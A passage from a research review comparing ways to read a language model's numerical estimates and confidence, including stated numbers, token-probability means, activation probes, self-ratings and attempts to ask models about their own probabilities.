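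The probe had the advantage of labelled examples, but it needed only 50 to beat the written numbers on nearly every statistic. Probes trained only on other statistics usually did worse than the written numbers. In one test, a probe trained on the populations of US states ranked counties by population worse than chance, even though the same model could write many of the county populations exactly. A probe's output depends heavily on its training data, and a probe can miss information that the model can write correctly.

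The comparison also left out the distribution over number tokens. Its mean might have recovered part of the probe's advantage without labelled examples.

### The distribution before the first digit

In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Llama-2-7B continued series of numbers, writing one digit per token, and probes learned to predict its answers rather than the true next numbers. For each series, the researchers sampled 100 answers to estimate the mean and median, and recorded the greedy answer. The probes received only the activations at the comma before the answer's first digit.

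On series with values between −1 and 1, the average squared error was 0.006 for both the mean and the median and 0.015 for the greedy answer, which corresponds to typical misses of 0.08 and 0.12. On series of different scales, the probes identified the order of magnitude more than 90% of the time, even though a number's size is only settled when the model writes a decimal point or stops. Further probes predicted the spread, measured as the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and their predictions closely followed the spread of the sampled answers.

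The researchers suggest that the greedy answer is harder to predict because it is a by-product of choosing one digit at a time. But it is also a noisier target. Guessing the average of each series gave a squared error of 0.035 for the mean and 0.065 for the greedy answer. The probes reduced these errors to 0.006 and 0.015, or by 83% and 77%, so much of the difference between the probes' errors may come from the noisier target.

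The researchers also compared the readings with the true next value in each series:

| Target | Error of the model's own value | Error of the probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 0.0668 | 0.0652 |
| Mean of 100 samples | 0.0555 | 0.0562 |
| Median of 100 samples | 0.0553 | 0.0561 |

Here the distribution and the activations nearly agree, and the greedy number differs from both. Because the probes were trained to predict the samples, this agreement shows that the activations encode the distribution, but it can't show that they encode a better estimate. The practical gain is speed, since one probe reading was about as accurate as the average of 20 to 25 samples.

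The probes were less reliable on new kinds of data. Probes trained only on artificial series produced 90% ranges that contained just 67.7% of the model's answers on real series.

### Probes on forecasting models

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a forecast would be right. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, reads news articles, reasons, answers a question about a future event in a few words, and writes the probability that its answer is correct. They repeated the test on two general-purpose GLM models.

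| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

For the forecasting model, the probe halved the calibration error but separated right from wrong answers no better than the stated probability did. Answers with higher stated probabilities were mostly right more often, but the stated probabilities were too high. Answers with a stated 93% were right 70% of the time, and those with a stated 75% were right 44% of the time. A table that converts 93% to 70% and 75% to 44% would correct much of this without access to activations. The probe was trained on actual outcomes, while the stated probabilities hadn't been adjusted using them, so the probe's lower calibration error doesn't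 show that the activations contain a better estimate.

A test on competition mathematics supports this. In that test, Sarfati and colleagues did recalibrate the stated confidence of a model that had been through calibration training. The recalibrated confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe still separated right from wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative.

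The GLM results are stronger evidence that the stated number leaves out information, because recalibration that keeps the order of the answers can't raise AUROC. Some of the reasoning texts given to the probes already contained the answer or a probability, which could have helped the probes. After the researchers removed these cases, the probes' advantage in AUROC was still clear for GLM-4.5-Air but could have been due to chance for GLM-4.7-Flash.

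The forecasting model's activations contained much of the information before any reasoning, since probes read at the end of the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76. But Podolak and Verma concluded from their tests that a model has to explore possible answers before it can judge its confidence. The news articles in the prompt may explain the difference. The forecasting model was right at least 86% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer and at most 33% of the time when they didn't, so a probe could do well partly by detecting whether the prompt contained a likely answer.

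### Models that rate their own states

Researchers also ask models to rate themselves, for example in assessments of AI welfare. These ratings can't be checked against a true value, so Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared them with probes. They tested eight chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters in 100 conversations each. After every reply, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, then removed the question so it couldn't affect the rest of the conversation.

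Martorell and Bianchi built each probe by instructing the model to act out opposite states, such as happy and sad, and comparing the activations. The probes therefore measure something like expressed mood, and the researchers take no position on whether the models have experiences.

They used the expected digit as the rating and compared it with the greedy digit and with one sampled at a temperature of 0.8. The greedy digit took few values, with an entropy of 0.53 to 1.06 bits depending on the state. The expected digit, sorted into the same ten bins, had 0.85 to 1.54 bits, about as much as the sampled digit. It also had the highest rank correlation with the probe read after the question:

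| State | Expected digit | Greedy digit | Sampled digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Interest | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Focus | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Impulsivity | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Some advantage is to be expected, because the model computes the digit probabilities from the same position at which the researchers read this probe.

The rating barely tracked the model's state before the question, which is the state one would want to measure. In the combinations of model and state where the probe and the rating had a clear positive association, the probe explained an average of 13.6% of the variation in ratings when read after the question, but only 2.0% when read during the preceding reply. Over ten turns, the ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose on average while the probe scores for the same states fell.

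The question itself changed the activations, shifting the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message from the user. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted the score just as much, so the mention of feelings isn't the cause.

The ratings were not specific either. A rating was more strongly associated with the probe for its own state than with any of the other three probes in only 9 of 32 combinations. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. The models' ratings of themselves were associated almost as strongly with their ratings of how the user seemed as with their ratings of "the assistant".

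The ratings are not arbitrary, though. When the researchers pushed the activations along a probe's direction, the rating changed as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations. The models do use this information, but as it stands after the question. Reading the expected digit measures the resulting rating more precisely, even if the state after the question is not the one we want to measure.

The study used one wording per state, compressed versions of the models and no reasoning. The link between the rating and the state before the question was no stronger in larger models, but the largest model tested was still small by current standards.

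Stated confidence has better support. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* found that Gemma 3 27B forms a representation of its confidence at the line break just after its answer, before the point in the prompt where it has to state that confidence. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for token probabilities. When the researchers replaced these activations with ones from a question on which the model was less confident, its stated confidence fell, and the reverse swap raised it. A model's stated confidence can therefore draw on a representation that formed before the model had to state it.

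### Asking a model about its own probabilities

If an interface hides the token probabilities, one might simply ask the model how likely it is to write each number. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this kind of self-knowledge in 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences that differed in a small detail of grammar and measured each model's preference in two ways:

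- Directly: the log-probability of the first sentence minus that of the second.
- By asking: the model's preference between the answers "1" and "2" to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?"

The models picked the grammatical sentence well above chance by both methods, so they could follow the questions. But the correlation between the preferences measured by the two methods never exceeded 0.25, even within the same model.

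A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model, such as one that differed only in its random training seed. If models could inspect their own probabilities, they should predict them better than another model's. Song and colleagues also found no such advantage when they asked models which of two words better continued a text.

Binder and colleagues (2025) did find signs of such an advantage, but in models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour. The tests with sentences don't involve numbers, but their results fit Thelwall and Yang's finding that GPT-4o mini's written percentages didn't match its own scoring. Repeated sampling is a safer way to estimate a hidden distribution than asking the model to describe it.

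### The same answer after different prompts

The token probabilities also depend on the preceding text, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* shows how much. The researchers had five open models answer questions from four datasets and state their confidence. They then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and measured the probability of the answer's tokens while changing only the prompt before them.

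The average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability. The gap in calibration error between stated and token confidence averaged 0.304 after the bare question, and changing the prompt shifted it by 0.287 on average. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt reversed which of the two was better calibrated.

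The prompt also changed how well token confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence, so which measure looked better depended on the prompt. Most of the change came from the instruction and little from where the answer began. Asking for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, was enough to erase the advantage of stated confidence.

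The study concludes that no prompt is neutral. When a model is scoring its own answers, it recommends reading token confidence after the prompt that produced the answer. A mean over number tokens likewise depends on both the model and the prompt. The weighted confidence digits of Merdjanovska and colleagues come from the same reply as the written percentage, so different prompts can't explain a disagreement between the two.

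Stated confidence can also vary with the form of the answer. Models' stated confidence in a correct answer rose by 0.114 when researchers supplied it in its standard form instead of a less common one.

### Tests for choosing a reading

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation a belief. The representation should be coherent, uniform across subjects, and accurate where we expect the model to be right, and the model should use it in producing its output. Similar tests can also compare a stated number, the distribution's mean and a probe's estimate.

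Accuracy on known quantities is the easiest thing to test. A fair comparison gives every reading the same labelled examples. If 50 examples train a probe, the same 50 can recalibrate the stated number and the distribution's mean, and a separate set of questions can then test all three.

A probe can learn a shortcut that works only on the test data, so accuracy alone isn't enough to trust it. Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that were over 80% accurate at telling true statements from false ones. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell to 40–60% once the statements included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

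Irrelevant inputs can also reveal that a probe relies on a shortcut. *Position* (2024) describes a probe that predicts inflation from the activations of a small language model for central-bank texts. If the probe reflected an understanding of the economy, sentences about birds should produce about the same predictions as random noise.

Stability under rewording tests whether a reading depends on the quantity or on the phrasing. One can ask for a share in percent and then as a number out of 1,000, or ask for the chance that a bridge reopens and the chance that it stays closed. A reading that never changes would look perfectly stable, so the variation between wordings has to be compared with the variation between questions:

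$$\text{stability}=\frac{s_b^2}{s_b^2+s_w^2}$$

Here $s_b$ is the standard deviation between questions, after averaging over many wordings of each, and $s_w$ is the typical standard deviation between wordings of the same question. Suppose a mean varies by 5 points between wordings and 20 between questions, while a stated number varies by 3 points between wordings and 4 between questions. The mean has a stability of 0.94 and the stated number 0.64, although the stated number changes less between wordings.

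The third test is whether a reading predicts the model's choices. Suppose a model states 60 guests for each of two weddings, but the means of its distributions are 52 and 66. One can then ask the model which wedding needs the larger hall. If, across many such ties, it usually picks the wedding with the higher mean, the distribution contains information that guides its choices and the stated number leaves out. The question needs a fresh conversation, because a model that has already written "60" twice may reason from those numbers.

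A more direct way to test a probe is to change the activations and see whether the answer changes accordingly, because a probe can read a quantity that the model doesn't use. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, probes could also detect confidence at positions where changing the activations had no effect on the stated confidence.

None of these studies applied all three tests to all three readings on the same questions, and different readings could do best on different tests. A probe might give the most accurate county statistics while the stated number best predicts which county the model recommends to a lender. The better reading would then depend on whether the goal is to estimate the statistic or to predict the model's behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model may have no representation that meets their standards, and think that describing it as having beliefs would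 then not be very useful. Similarly, there may be no single number that deserves to be called the model's own estimate.
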